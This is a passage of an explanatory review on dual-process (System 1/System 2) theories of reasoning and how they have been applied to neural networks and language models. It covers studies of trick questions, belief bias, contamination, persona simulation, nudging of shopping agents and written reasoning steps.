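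The researchers then tested which of several mathematical models best reproduced each person's choices, response times and confidence. One model processes all the evidence at once. Experts and stocks form a network in which each strengthens or weakens the others until one stock and the evidence for it dominate. The rival models work in steps, for example by adding up the experts' ratings or by following the most accurate expert who favours one stock over the other. If deliberation were a different process, more people in the deliberate group than in the intuitive group should have used the step-by-step strategies. Forst and Glöckner found no detectable shift towards those strategies, and the network model matched the deliberate group's choices slightly better than the intuitive group's.

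Evans and Stanovich reply that such critics confuse types of processing with styles of thinking. Styles vary by degree because people can deliberate more or less carefully, but this variation lies within Type 2 processing and does not show that Type 1 gradually turns into it. This reply is compatible with the results of Forst and Glöckner, who acknowledge that their instructions may have changed only how carefully people checked, and that their experiment is not evidence against separate processes for holding back a response or sustaining a supposition.

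They also cite a 2009 eye-tracking study in which people told to deliberate looked at the information much as intuitive deciders did, but double-checked more. People told to calculate weighted sums spent unusually long looking at each item. Careful choice may therefore be a longer version of the same process as intuitive choice, while explicit calculation is a different process.

The one-process and two-process views may be closer than they sound. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, note that researchers still dispute whether there are two distinct and coherent systems. They describe a view on which Type 2 processing is the repeated, conscious use of Type 1 mechanisms, with working memory holding the results. A single mechanism could then produce two recognisably different kinds of thinking. Giving up the second system would not remove the switch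 problem because, as De Neys points out, a thinker with one process still has to decide when to put more effort into it.

### Which parts can test a machine?

Tests of whether machines reason need only a difference between answers that a thinker has ready and answers that it must build from intermediate results. Nobody in these debates denies that difference, and it doesn't require two separate systems in the brain. An adult remembers 3 × 4, but to find 34 × 27 might work out 34 × 20 = 680 and 34 × 7 = 238, hold both in mind, and add them to get 918. If deliberation is repeated use of one mechanism, having only one network doesn't rule out deliberation in a language model.

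A correct answer to a conflict problem is weaker evidence of System 2 reasoning than it once seemed, because people often reach that answer immediately. A machine may also do so because the problem was in its training text. To show that a machine overrode a tempting wrong answer, a researcher needs evidence that it initially favored that answer. Researchers can look for this evidence with the two-response method, which compares an immediate answer with a later one.

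Time spent thinking is a poor sign of good reasoning, even in people. *Thinking in Vain*, a 2026 analysis of data from 2,428 people, showed that thinking longer did not substantially help the most biased people correct their errors. In Behavioural Public Policy Blog's *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)* (2026), Jérémie Beucler and De Neys write that paying people for correct answers, even very large sums, makes little difference and can hurt. A machine that writes a long, mistaken argument may therefore be failing in a way people also do, and the argument's length alone is weak evidence of whether the machine was reasoning.

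A sound justification is somewhat better evidence of deliberation than a correct answer alone. Beauvais (2024), in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, gave people a fast and a slow block of problems. On two of the three tasks, people were more likely to justify a correct answer properly after deliberating than after answering intuitively. But participants in Wason and Evans's card experiment gave reasons that had not produced their choices.

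Conflict-detection studies also measure how confident people are in their answers. A person who chooses the wrong answer with less confidence than usual has responded to something in the problem that the choice alone doesn't reveal. Researchers can look for the same thing in a language model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the tempting answer in the conflict version of a problem, where that answer is wrong, and in the control version, where it is right.

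## How did the distinction come to be applied to neural networks?

Researchers were comparing neural networks with human intuition a decade before Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2. In the 1980s a growing group of psychologists and computer scientists, the connectionists, built small neural networks as models of the mind. The established view was that the mind works like a conventional computer program, manipulating symbols according to rules. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, applied each view to a different part of human thinking.

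Paul Smolensky distinguished a conscious rule interpreter from an intuitive processor. The rule interpreter follows instructions that people can put into words, such as the laws of physics or the procedures of an organisation. Such knowledge is useful to a society because many people can learn it and check whether a conclusion follows from it, and beginners can apply it without much experience. The intuitive processor handles perception, fluent speech and most other skilled behaviour.

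On the established view, the intuitive processor would also run rules, but unconsciously. Smolensky thought it worked like a network, in which each unit influences another by its own activation multiplied by the weight between them. In a much simplified network for deciding whether a penguin is a bird, a "has feathers" unit with activation 1 pushes the "bird" unit up through a weight of 0.9, and a "cannot fly" unit with activation 1 pushes it down through a weight of −0.4. The total is 0.5, so the penguin still counts as a bird, although a strict rule that all birds fly would have excluded it. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, the activity of many units represents a concept like "bird", and each unit represents some finer feature.

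Such a network can behave almost as if it applied strict rules while containing none. Conscious rule-following was harder to explain, and he noted in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) that connectionists had traditionally ignored it. He hypothesized that it emerges, one step at a time, from memory and language processes that run in parallel. One mechanism would then produce both kinds of thinking, which is close to the later view that Type 2 processing is the repeated use of Type 1 mechanisms. But he thought it "far from clear" that connectionist models had the computing power for high-level thought.

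### The charge that networks only associate

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built from symbols, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. A network with one unit for each thought could have the first thought and lack the second.

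The same problem affects inference. From "it is cold and it is wet", a person can infer "it is cold", and can do the same for any two statements joined by "and". A symbolic program can do this with one rule that applies to the form of the sentence. A network might have a unit for the whole statement strongly connected to a unit for "it is cold", but it would need another such connection for every other pair of statements. Such a network would only associate, and Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that psychologists had settled the case against association about thirty years earlier.

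They accepted that a network could be wired to work as a symbolic computer. But they argued that connectionism would then describe the hardware on which thinking runs and leave the symbolic theory of thinking unchanged. Connectionists could therefore explain systematic thought only by giving up their claim to a new theory of it.

This argument is about what a network's design guarantees, so a particular network could still learn to be systematic from its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that systematic thought would then be a lucky result of training, whereas in people it is the norm. Some later researchers argued that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, but that network theories had still not explained the systematicity it does have.

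The computer scientist Ron Sun combined the two approaches in Clarion, a program for simulating human learning that his group began developing in the 1990s. Each part of Clarion has a lower level of neural networks, which hold implicit knowledge, and an upper level of explicit rules. When an action chosen by the lower level succeeds, Clarion can turn it into a rule and refine the rule with further experience. Learning can therefore go from skill to rule, as well as from rule to skill as it does when a pianist practises.

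### Expert Iteration: search as System 2

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) applied Kahneman's terms to a program that learned a board game. They compared a network that picks a move in one forward pass to System 1, and a tree search, which works through possible moves and replies, to System 2. Their method, Expert Iteration, copies the way people improve at games by using both, since good intuitions tell them which lines of play to analyse and analysis in turn improves their intuitions.

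The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own two opposite edges. The network is the apprentice and the search is the expert.

1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from the games.
2. In each position, the expert simulates 10,000 ways the game could continue, spending more simulations on moves that turn out well.
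3. The program trains a new apprentice to predict, from the position alone, what share of the simulations the expert spent on each move.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next round of searches, and the loop starts again.

In step 4, the search picks which move to explore next by giving each one a score. Leaving out a refinement, the score is

r/n + c√(ln N / n) + 100p/(n + 1)

Here n is how often the search has tried the move, r is the sum of the results, N is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's average result, and the second favours moves the search has rarely tried. The third is the apprentice's intuition, where p is the probability the apprentice gives the move. If p is 0.3, this term is 30 before the first try, 0.3 after 99 tries and 0.03 after 999. The apprentice's intuition therefore guides the search at first, and the simulation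 results gradually outweigh it.

A network trained on 400,000 moves chosen by an unguided search won 87 of 162 games against that search, so one forward pass played about as well as 10,000 simulations. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the unguided search in 97 percent of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but an unguided search given twice as many simulations won only 56 percent of its games against the original. After repeated rounds of training, the program won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a specialised Hex program, at 10,000 simulations each, and 59 percent when MoHex had ten times as many. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain it. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by essentially the same method, which its developers had found independently.

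The search has some features of deliberate reasoning because programmers built them in. It stores intermediate results, and it explores a hypothetical move without changing the real board, which is a simple kind of cognitive decoupling. It doesn't face the switch problem, because it runs the same number of simulations in every position, however easy. The network itself doesn't deliberate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can turn the results of deliberation into intuition, as people do with practice, but it provides little evidence about whether a network can deliberate.

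### Bengio and the conscious bottleneck

Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wanted the network itself to deliberate. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), he proposed building into networks the assumption that a conscious thought combines only a few concepts yet can be a true or useful statement about the world. He used "consciousness" to mean attention to information that a person can report and reason with, and set aside the question of what experience feels like.

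In his design, a network first computes h, a very long list of numbers that represents everything the system currently takes in. An attention mechanism then selects a much shorter list, c, as the thought of the moment:

c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t)

The thought at time t depends on the full state h_t, the previous thought c_{t−1}, and random noise z_t, which lets the system try out different thoughts. Suppose a camera shows a pile of blocks at the edge of a table. Predicting every pixel of the next few seconds is hopeless, but "the pile will fall off" involves only a few concepts and may be easy to predict. Bengio proposed that reasoning is basically a sequence of such small thoughts. He reported no experiments and did not yet mention System 1 or System 2.

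Yoshua Bengio applied the distinction to neural networks in his 2019 lecture "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning" at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) quotes him as writing in 2019 that typical System 2 tasks "require a sequence of conscious steps" and so take longer. He concluded that System 2 abilities are closely related to consciousness.

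In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) assigned to System 2 the abilities people need in unfamiliar situations: recombining old knowledge to solve a new problem, imagining explanations and future outcomes, planning, and working out what causes what. A driver on a familiar road can chat with a passenger, but has to stop talking and think on meeting a roadblock. A System 1 response can take as little as a tenth of a second, while a controlled sequence of thoughts usually takes seconds. But System 2 relies on System 1 for most of its work. A person making a plan can't examine every option, so System 1 supplies the few worth considering, as the apprentice does in Expert Iteration.

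The link with consciousness comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed. In this theory, the brain has many specialised parts that work in parallel and share a workspace that can hold very little at once, so thinking a problem through takes several steps. Whatever enters the workspace becomes conscious and available to all the parts. Every part has to be able to use what enters, which lets the parts combine in new ways, and Goyal and Bengio thought this was how people handle situations they have never encountered.

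They believed that networks lacked this last ability. Networks did well on test examples that resembled their training data and much worse when the data changed, whereas people can even follow a science-fiction story about events that could never happen. E = mc² holds whatever else changes, but a formula that predicts 5 percent growth every year fails when the economy changes, and networks tended to learn the second kind of formula. They thought more data and computing power would help, but would not be enough without changes to the design of networks.

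Attention, which neural networks already used, partly answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use it to choose which information a computation works on. The computation that finds who does the loving can therefore take John as its input in "John loves Mary" and Mary in "Mary loves John", much as a variable in a program can take different values. Goyal and Bengio considered this a form of variable binding, but thought that networks still needed firmer choices between inputs and better ways of deciding which pieces of knowledge to combine.

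Bengio defined System 2 through consciousness, which Evans and Stanovich regard as only a correlate of Type 2 processing. The two accounts are closer than this difference suggests, because Bengio's workspace has a strict limit on how much it holds and so resembles working memory, which is part of Evans and Stanovich's definition. His account can also be tested on a machine without deciding whether the machine is conscious.

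Developers of reasoning models later took a simpler route, mostly keeping the transformer and using the written chain of thought as the bottleneck, since each forward pass adds only one token to it.

### Where Kahneman differed

Kahneman partly agreed with the comparison. In a January 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described deep learning as more like System 1 than System 2, because it matches patterns and predicts what comes next. He thought it could not reason and had no way to represent causes or meaning.

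But Kahneman's System 1 could do more than the version to which neural networks were being compared. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, System 1 sees causes and intentions without effort and maintains a model of what is normal in a person's world. That February, Kahneman spoke with Bengio and two other deep learning pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He said that System 1 knows language, and he associated System 2 with manipulating symbols. A network that matches patterns but has no grasp of causes would therefore fall short of human System 1 as well as System 2.

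### What the labels mean now

AI researchers now often use the terms for two ways of running a language model. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning models, classes ordinary language models such as GPT-4o as System 1 because they answer quickly and without step-by-step analysis, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as System 2. The survey also counts symbolic logic programs, tree search and reinforcement learning as early System 2 technologies, although reinforcement learning is a training method and can just as well produce a fast, automatic skill.

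Li and colleagues also cite phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in the output of reasoning models as signs that the models check their work. This is weak evidence, because developers can insert such phrases themselves. When the developers of the model Marco-o1 generated long chains of thought for it, they added a line at each point of the search suggesting that there might be a mistake and that it was time to start again.

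Roitman (2026) applies the labels the other way round in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a manual for engineers. The manual calls GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time. Roitman's System 1 models make a decision, such as whether an email is spam or which tool a program should use next, in one or a few forward passes. They take 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model. Roitman recommends passing a case to the slower model when the fast model's confidence is low.

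| Source | Fast side | What counts as System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smolensky, in his own terms | Intuitive processor | Conscious rule interpreter |
| Sun's Clarion, in its own terms | Implicit knowledge in networks | Explicit rules |
| Anthony and colleagues | A network choosing a move in one pass | Tree search |
| Goyal and Bengio | Habitual, unconscious processing | A sequence of conscious thoughts, usually expressible in words |
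| Li and colleagues | A language model without step-by-step analysis | A reasoning model working step by step |
| Roitman | A model that returns a decision in one or a few passes | A language model writing token by token |

When a model answers the bat-and-ball problem with "5 cents" and no working, Li and colleagues would say it is using System 1, while Roitman would say it is using System 2. Both classifications help estimate cost and speed, but neither shows whether the model reasoned.

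Dual-process theory is popular in AI research. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,006 papers on language models that cited psychology research, nearly all from the 2023 and 2024 editions of leading AI conferences and one journal. The theory received 236 citations in the psychology of judgment and decision-making, more than any other theory in that field, and another 103 in the psychology of social behaviour. These counts are approximate, because a language model decided from titles and abstracts which psychology papers dealt with the theory. AI researchers used it to explain why models invent facts or show social biases, and to motivate methods that make models plan or write out their steps.

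Jiang and colleagues examined how well AI researchers use psychology by looking closely at a different topic, theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want. They found papers that treated tests of different abilities as equivalent, and papers that cited a few famous studies and overlooked relevant but less known ones. They consider these general problems in how AI research borrows from psychology, but they did not check the dual-process papers in the same detail. Their own summary of dual-process theory calls System 1 unconscious and System 2 conscious, as though awareness were part of the definition.

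## Do language models fall for the questions that trick human intuition?

Some early language models fell for such questions more often than people do, but later models rarely fall for them. The best-known evidence comes from *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023). The study tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4 (2023), on 200 new trick questions. Of these, 150 were new versions of the three problems in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, since the originals and their solutions were probably in the models' training text. The other 50 were semantic illusions, which contain a false assumption that readers tend to overlook, like the question about Moses and the Ark.

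The potato, jacket and whale questions below come from Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper.

| Modelled on | New question | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more. What does the camera cost? | $0.20 | $0.40 |
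| Widgets | Seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours. How long do four people take to tailor four? | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| Lily pads | A bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to half fill it? | 59 days | 30 days |
| Moses and the Ark | Where on their bodies do whales have their gills? | Whales have no gills | On the sides of their heads |

The first question works like the bat-and-ball problem. Subtracting a dollar from the total gives the tempting but wrong answer of 40 cents, and halving that gives the correct answer, 20 cents.

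The researchers also recruited 500 people online to answer four questions each and excluded 45 who said they had used a language model or other outside help. The results on the 150 reflection problems were as follows.

| | Correct | Tempting answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
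| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one of them with "a lot". GPT-3-curie's few correct answers look accidental, because nearly all were on the widget problems, where repeating the most common number in the question gives the right answer. As the models got better at understanding the questions, they gave the intuitive but wrong answer more often, but the ChatGPT models largely avoided it.

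Semantic illusions produced a similar pattern. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. When a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers asked it separately where the church was, and counted the answer as a tempting error only if it correctly said Barcelona. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer to 72 percent of the illusions and was right on 18 percent. People gave the tempting answer to 64 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 was right on 74 percent and ChatGPT-4 on 88 percent.

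A tempting answer to an illusion is arguably not always a mistake. People in conversation often let a small error pass and answer the question the speaker probably meant, as someone who names Gaudí does. Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether a model should do the same.

### Written steps and worked examples

Most of the ChatGPT models' answers included written reasoning, and the earlier models' answers did not. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, and it wrote out steps every time. Its tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but when it avoided the trap it usually got the algebra wrong. Correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent, and other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent.

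The ChatGPT models were also told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4 fell from 95 to 88 percent correct, and the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong rose from 0 to 10 percent. Writing out steps therefore helped, but it can't explain most of the improvement since GPT-3.

GPT-3-davinci-003 also improved quickly, without writing any steps, when the researchers put other solved problems of the same type before each question.

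| Problem type | No examples | After examples | Formula that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widgets | 2% | 92% after two | Repeat the time in the question |
| Lily pads | 12% | 92% after seven | Subtract one from the total time |
| Bat and ball | 0% | 78% after 30 | (Total − difference) ÷ 2 |

The researchers describe this as the model developing better intuitions. The formulas in the last column show how simple such an intuition may be. Repeating the time works for the jackets only because the number of people always equals the number of jackets. If four people had to tailor eight jackets, each would make two, and the answer would be 14 hours.

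### Were the quick errors System 1?

A person who gives a tempting wrong answer may have deliberated badly, so the answer alone doesn't prove that System 1 produced it. Hagendorff and colleagues thought the case was clearer for language models, because each token comes from a single pass through the network's layers, with no chance to re-examine an assumption or try another approach. They concluded that a model's intuitive errors "can only stem from a system-1-like process".

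This conclusion rests on the design of the network, and the experiment did little to test it. By the same argument, every answer without written steps is a System 1 answer, including the 88 percent that ChatGPT-4 got right when it had to be brief. The researchers accept this and attribute those answers to well-developed intuition. On that reading, no result on the trick questions could have counted against the conclusion.

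A forward pass meets part of Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 1 processing, because it runs whenever there is input. It is harder to say whether it also works without anything like working memory. A pass goes through many layers in sequence, so an early layer might subtract a dollar to get 40 cents, and a later layer might halve the result. The experiment recorded only the models' answers, and the paper reporting it suggests studying the networks' activity next.

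They also argued that poor mathematical ability was unlikely to explain the errors, since the tempting answers require arithmetic too and the model improved with examples. But halving 60 is much easier than solving an equation. Even when GPT-3-davinci-003 tried algebra, it got 72 percent of the problems wrong, so it may have given the easy answer because it could not find the right one. The semantic illusions are better evidence because the researchers had checked that the model knew the relevant fact.

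### Judging an argument by its conclusion

A believable conclusion can tempt people much like an easy number does, as Evans's experiments with vitamin tablets and cigarettes showed. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for this belief bias in Google's Chinchilla and PaLM 2 models and in GPT-3.5. They wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to both the models and people.

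In the easiest task, the premise might be that puddles are bigger than seas, and people and models had to choose whether seas are then bigger or smaller than puddles. Both nearly always chose correctly, and the researchers detected no effect of belief on accuracy.

The second kind asked whether an argument was valid. For example, if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People often accept this argument, but they are much less likely to accept one of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors. Both the models and the people tended to call an argument valid when they found its conclusion believable, and most paid more attention to the logic when they did not.

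The third kind was Wason's card puzzle, with either an arbitrary rule or a realistic one. A realistic rule might be that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, with cards that show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The cards to check are the beer and the 16. In this experiment people did no better than chance on either version, except for the slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds and beat chance only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, and realistic rules helped them at least as much.

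The models' mistakes differed from people's, however. People again tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often, and more often picked a card like the soda, which can't break the rule.

Lampinen and colleagues also measured the models' confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. The models were generally less confident when a conclusion contradicted common beliefs. On the first two kinds of problem, they were also less confident on questions that people took longer to answer. This resembles the doubt that psychologists find in conflict-detection studies.

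Belief bias persisted in open models from 2024 and 2025. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 arguments about things like dogs and cats. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its steps first.

| Argument | Logic | Conclusion | Immediate | With steps |
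|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | Valid | Believable | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | Valid | Unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | Invalid | Believable | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | Invalid | Unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% |

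The researchers measured the bias by calculating how much a helpful conclusion raised accuracy on valid arguments and on invalid ones, then averaging the two gains. For the immediate answers this is ½[(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 0 means that belief makes no difference and 1 means that it decides the answer. With written steps, the bias fell to 0.096. For the newer and smaller Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

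The researchers then examined the models' activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces. They averaged the activations for arguments that a model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. They did the same for single statements that the model called true or false. In the two models they examined most closely, the two differences pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the difference between "true" and "false" to the activations during a logic problem could flip the model's verdict on validity. A correction meant to separate the two concepts cut Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 0.348 to 0.072, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

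In these models, judging whether an argument is valid partly overlaps with judging whether its conclusion is true. Writing out reasoning steps reduced the bias without making the directions for validity and truth less alike, and the experiments don't show how.

### What a shared mistake can show

When a model makes the same mistakes as people on the same problems, it is responding to what a problem is about as well as to its logic. Its mistakes can still have a different cause. Psychologists often attribute human errors to people saving effort or having limited working memory, but a model saves no computation by giving the tempting answer.

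Lampinen and colleagues suggest two other causes. A model may copy mistakes that people made in the text it learned from. Or it may learn, as people perhaps do, that believable conclusions are usually right, which helps it predict ordinary text. Bertolazzi and colleagues offer a version of the second explanation. They suggest that most valid arguments in print start from true premises, so a model's training text contains few valid arguments with false conclusions. They did not test this, but one way would be to train models on text with more valid arguments from false premises.

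Human-like errors are also weak evidence for two systems. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a single network gave biased or logical answers depending on the context. After seeing a few solved examples, Chinchilla went from heavily biased to nearly perfect on the easiest problems. They suggest that a model may learn for itself when to reject the tempting answer, without a separate symbolic system. This fits one-process theories of human thinking, but it doesn't prove that the brain works the same way.

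### Questions that models have seen before

In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what the bat-and-ball problem was. Without searching the web, it stated the problem, solved the equation, and described how psychologists use the problem to study System 1 and System 2. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the training text includes test questions or close copies of them.

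New numbers and objects don't fully solve the problem. Nighojkar and colleagues criticise Hagendorff's 150 reflection problems as three templates with the details changed. The solved-examples experiment supports this criticism, because the model needed only two to 30 examples to pick up a template. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have seen enough similar problems to solve them "from memory". They think this is less likely for semantic illusions, which vary much more.

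Contamination also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. Accounts of the bat-and-ball problem usually include the tempting answer beside the correct one, so a model that answers "10 cents" could have learned it from them.

Familiarity with the questions also affects people's scores. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave 473 adults an established reflection test and a new one. Between 41 and 75 percent had seen each question on the established test before, compared with 5 to 32 percent for the new one. On the established test, people gave the tempting answer to 16 percent of the questions they recognised and 34 percent of those they didn't. Some of this gap may reflect differences between people who take many tests and those who don't, since the earlier study of repeat test-takers found that retaking the test barely raises scores. Either way, human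 scores on a familiar test are an uncertain standard for judging machines.

A model may answer even a reworded riddle correctly by following a template. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the problem so that recalling the original answer and following the template would both give a wrong answer.

### Copying the spread of human answers

Some researchers want models to make human mistakes because they hope to use the models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. Such a model has to reproduce the whole spread of answers, right and wrong, that a group of people would give.

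Nighojkar and colleagues had 60 people judge how well conclusions followed from their premises, on a six-point scale from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". Each person answered twice, as in Bago and De Neys's experiments. The first time, they were under a time limit, had to solve a riddle between reading the premise and the conclusion, and could not look back. The second time, they could see both and had two minutes to think. The researchers then told language models to adopt personalities, such as organised or careless, and used a search program to find the mixture of personalities whose answers best matched people's.

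The personalities improved the match, and the openly available Llama and Mistral models did better than OpenAI's. But the researchers fitted the mixture to human answers, so a close match shows that the mixture can describe how people's answers vary, not that any one model reaches its answers as people do. They also had GPT-4 write the questions, to avoid any that were already in the models' training data, and this may have favoured wording that is natural to language models.

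Weatherhead and colleagues gave models more demanding roles, having each one take the two reflection tests as people with given ages, jobs, personalities and levels of reflection. One question on the established test asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. A hole contains no dirt, but the tempting answer is 27 cubic feet. A model playing an unreflective character should often say 27.

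| Model | Setting | Tempting answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning off | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High reasoning | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking off | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking on | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Reasoning off | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | High reasoning | 12.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Default | 36.2% |

People gave the tempting wrong answer 33 percent of the time on the established test, after an adjustment for familiarity, and 41 percent of the time on the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right, whatever character it was playing, unless the researchers told it that plausible mistakes were part of playing the role correctly. Even then, it gave tempting wrong answers in only 10 percent of cases.

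Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the tempting answer more often when they thought first, the opposite of what the theory predicts for people. The models may have used the extra steps to work out what a careless person would say, so the "intuitive" error would come from deliberation, but Weatherhead and colleagues did not test this explanation. The models were playing roles, so their errors don't show that they would fall for the questions when answering as themselves.

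The models' errors also followed a different pattern from people's. A person's score on one test only roughly predicted their score on the other, with a correlation of 0.36. For the three models that made mistakes in the full study, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97. Those models seem to have had a general tendency to answer well or badly, while people find some questions more tempting than others.

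Garden-path sentences, like some sums, mislead people at first. Readers misinterpret "The old man the boats" until they realise that "man" is a verb. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought for sentences that people find difficult. But it also wrote long, repetitive chains for ordinary sentences included for comparison, so its behaviour only partly resembled human difficulty.

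### Nudging a shopping agent

Unlike trick questions, many everyday choices have no right answer, and a website's layout can sway them. Psychologists call such influences nudges. They matter for AI agents, which operate websites and other software on a person's behalf. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, built on six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, shop in a simulated online grocery. Each chose one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta.

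For a third of the agents, the shop had already selected one product in each category. Another third saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The rest saw neither. The researchers varied which product they nudged agents towards, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose that product half the time.

The researchers classed the preselected product as a Type 1 nudge, since it works on people who don't stop to think, and the label as a Type 2 nudge, since a shopper has to consider it. Half the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high.

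With reasoning off, agents kept the preselected product about 92 percent of the time, and with high reasoning about 86 percent. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the label, as the researchers had predicted. Agents chose the labelled product 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with it. Models differed widely. High reasoning cut how often Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent, which is about chance, and raised how often GPT-5.4-mini chose the labelled product from 91 to 99 percent.

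The agents responded more strongly to both nudges than the people in the study the experiment was based on. The agents don't get tired or bored of comparing products, so the usual explanation for why people keep a default doesn't obviously apply to them. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the training data or training that rewards models for following human preferences.

It is less clear that following the label was a mistake. The agents had to choose between two similar products for someone whose tastes they didn't know, and customer satisfaction is relevant information. An agent that reasons more carefully might sensibly give it more weight. Showing that the label misled them would have required a case where the better-rated product was the worse choice, for example because it cost far more or didn't suit the meal.

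## What does writing out steps add?

Writing out steps helped GPT-3-davinci-003 avoid tempting answers and reduced belief bias in Qwen2.5-32B. One likely reason is that a network can perform only a limited number of operations in a row before it has to produce a token.

A forward pass sends the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but it can only build on results from earlier layers. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. Some problems therefore need more consecutive operations than one pass can perform.

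### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps pairs of cups eight times. Where does the ball end up?

| Swap | Positions exchanged | Ball is now in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | 4 |

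A model that writes one token per swap writes the last column from top to bottom: 4, 2, 2, 5, 1, 3, 3, 4. For each token, it needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap. A thousand swaps would take more steps, but no step would be harder.

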